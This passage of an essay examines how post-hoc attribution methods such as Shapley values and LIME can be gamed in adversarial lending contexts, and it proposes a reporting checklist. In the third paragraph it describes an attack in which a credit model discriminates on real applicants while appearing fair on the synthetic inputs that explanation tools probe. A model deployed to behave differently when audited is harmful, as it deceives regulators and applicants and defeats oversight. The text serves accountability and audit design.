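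The most serious objection is that whoever chooses the method may have an interest in the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging or scientific research, from adversarial ones. When a customer wants to contest a bank's refusal of a loan, the bank gains nothing from an explanation that helps her. Because many explanations are defensible, the bank can pick the one that suits it without anyone noticing.

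The loan model shows how easily a lender could choose a method for the answer it gives. A lender accused of favouring the rich can use the Shapley value and report that credit history was the main reason for the score. If it would rather report income, it can use Integrated Gradients, or keep the Shapley value and compare the applicant with the person at (1, 2). In each case, it could hide its motive by claiming, plausibly, that it chose the method to suit the purpose.

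If the lender has to state the goal, method and baseline before it sees any applications, it can no longer pick a different explanation for each applicant. This helps, but the lender can still choose the method that makes it look best on average. It can also design the model to mislead the method. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates among real applicants but not on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP use, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. Announcing KernelSHAP in advance would not prevent this.

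Bordt and colleagues conclude that these explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings. Testing an explanation can at best show that it is consistent with the decision, and they think it is usually better to test the decisions themselves. Where society won't give the lender any discretion, they would require interpretable models instead of black boxes. I think they are right about explanations that the lender both chooses and computes. Their objection is weaker if a regulator sets the question and the method, and an independent examiner can run the model.

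### What to report

Even in cooperative settings, readers can't judge whether a method suits their question unless they know what was computed. Sarpong and Commey's checklist (July 2026) asks anyone who publishes attributions to report ten things:

1. the model, its training data and the output to be explained;
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display;
3. the baseline or reference data;
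4. the value function, or the way the method alters the inputs;
5. the path, or the rule for sampling groups of features;
6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't;
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error;
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised;
9. one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability;
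10. the known failures that could occur in this setting.

One example is a credit model with 14 features, explained with TreeSHAP, an exact method for decision trees. The one-paragraph report states that values for absent features are drawn independently from 1,000 reference records. It also warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which could distort their scores.

Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The third and fourth items would have settled many disputes about "the" Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey want readers to be able to decide whether an attribution suits the user's question, but no item requires authors to state that question. An author could complete all ten items for the loan officer's explanation and then send the same scores to the applicant as advice. The checklist needs another item at the top, stating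 who will use the explanation and for what decision. Where the parties' interests conflict, this item should also give the date the lender committed to the method.
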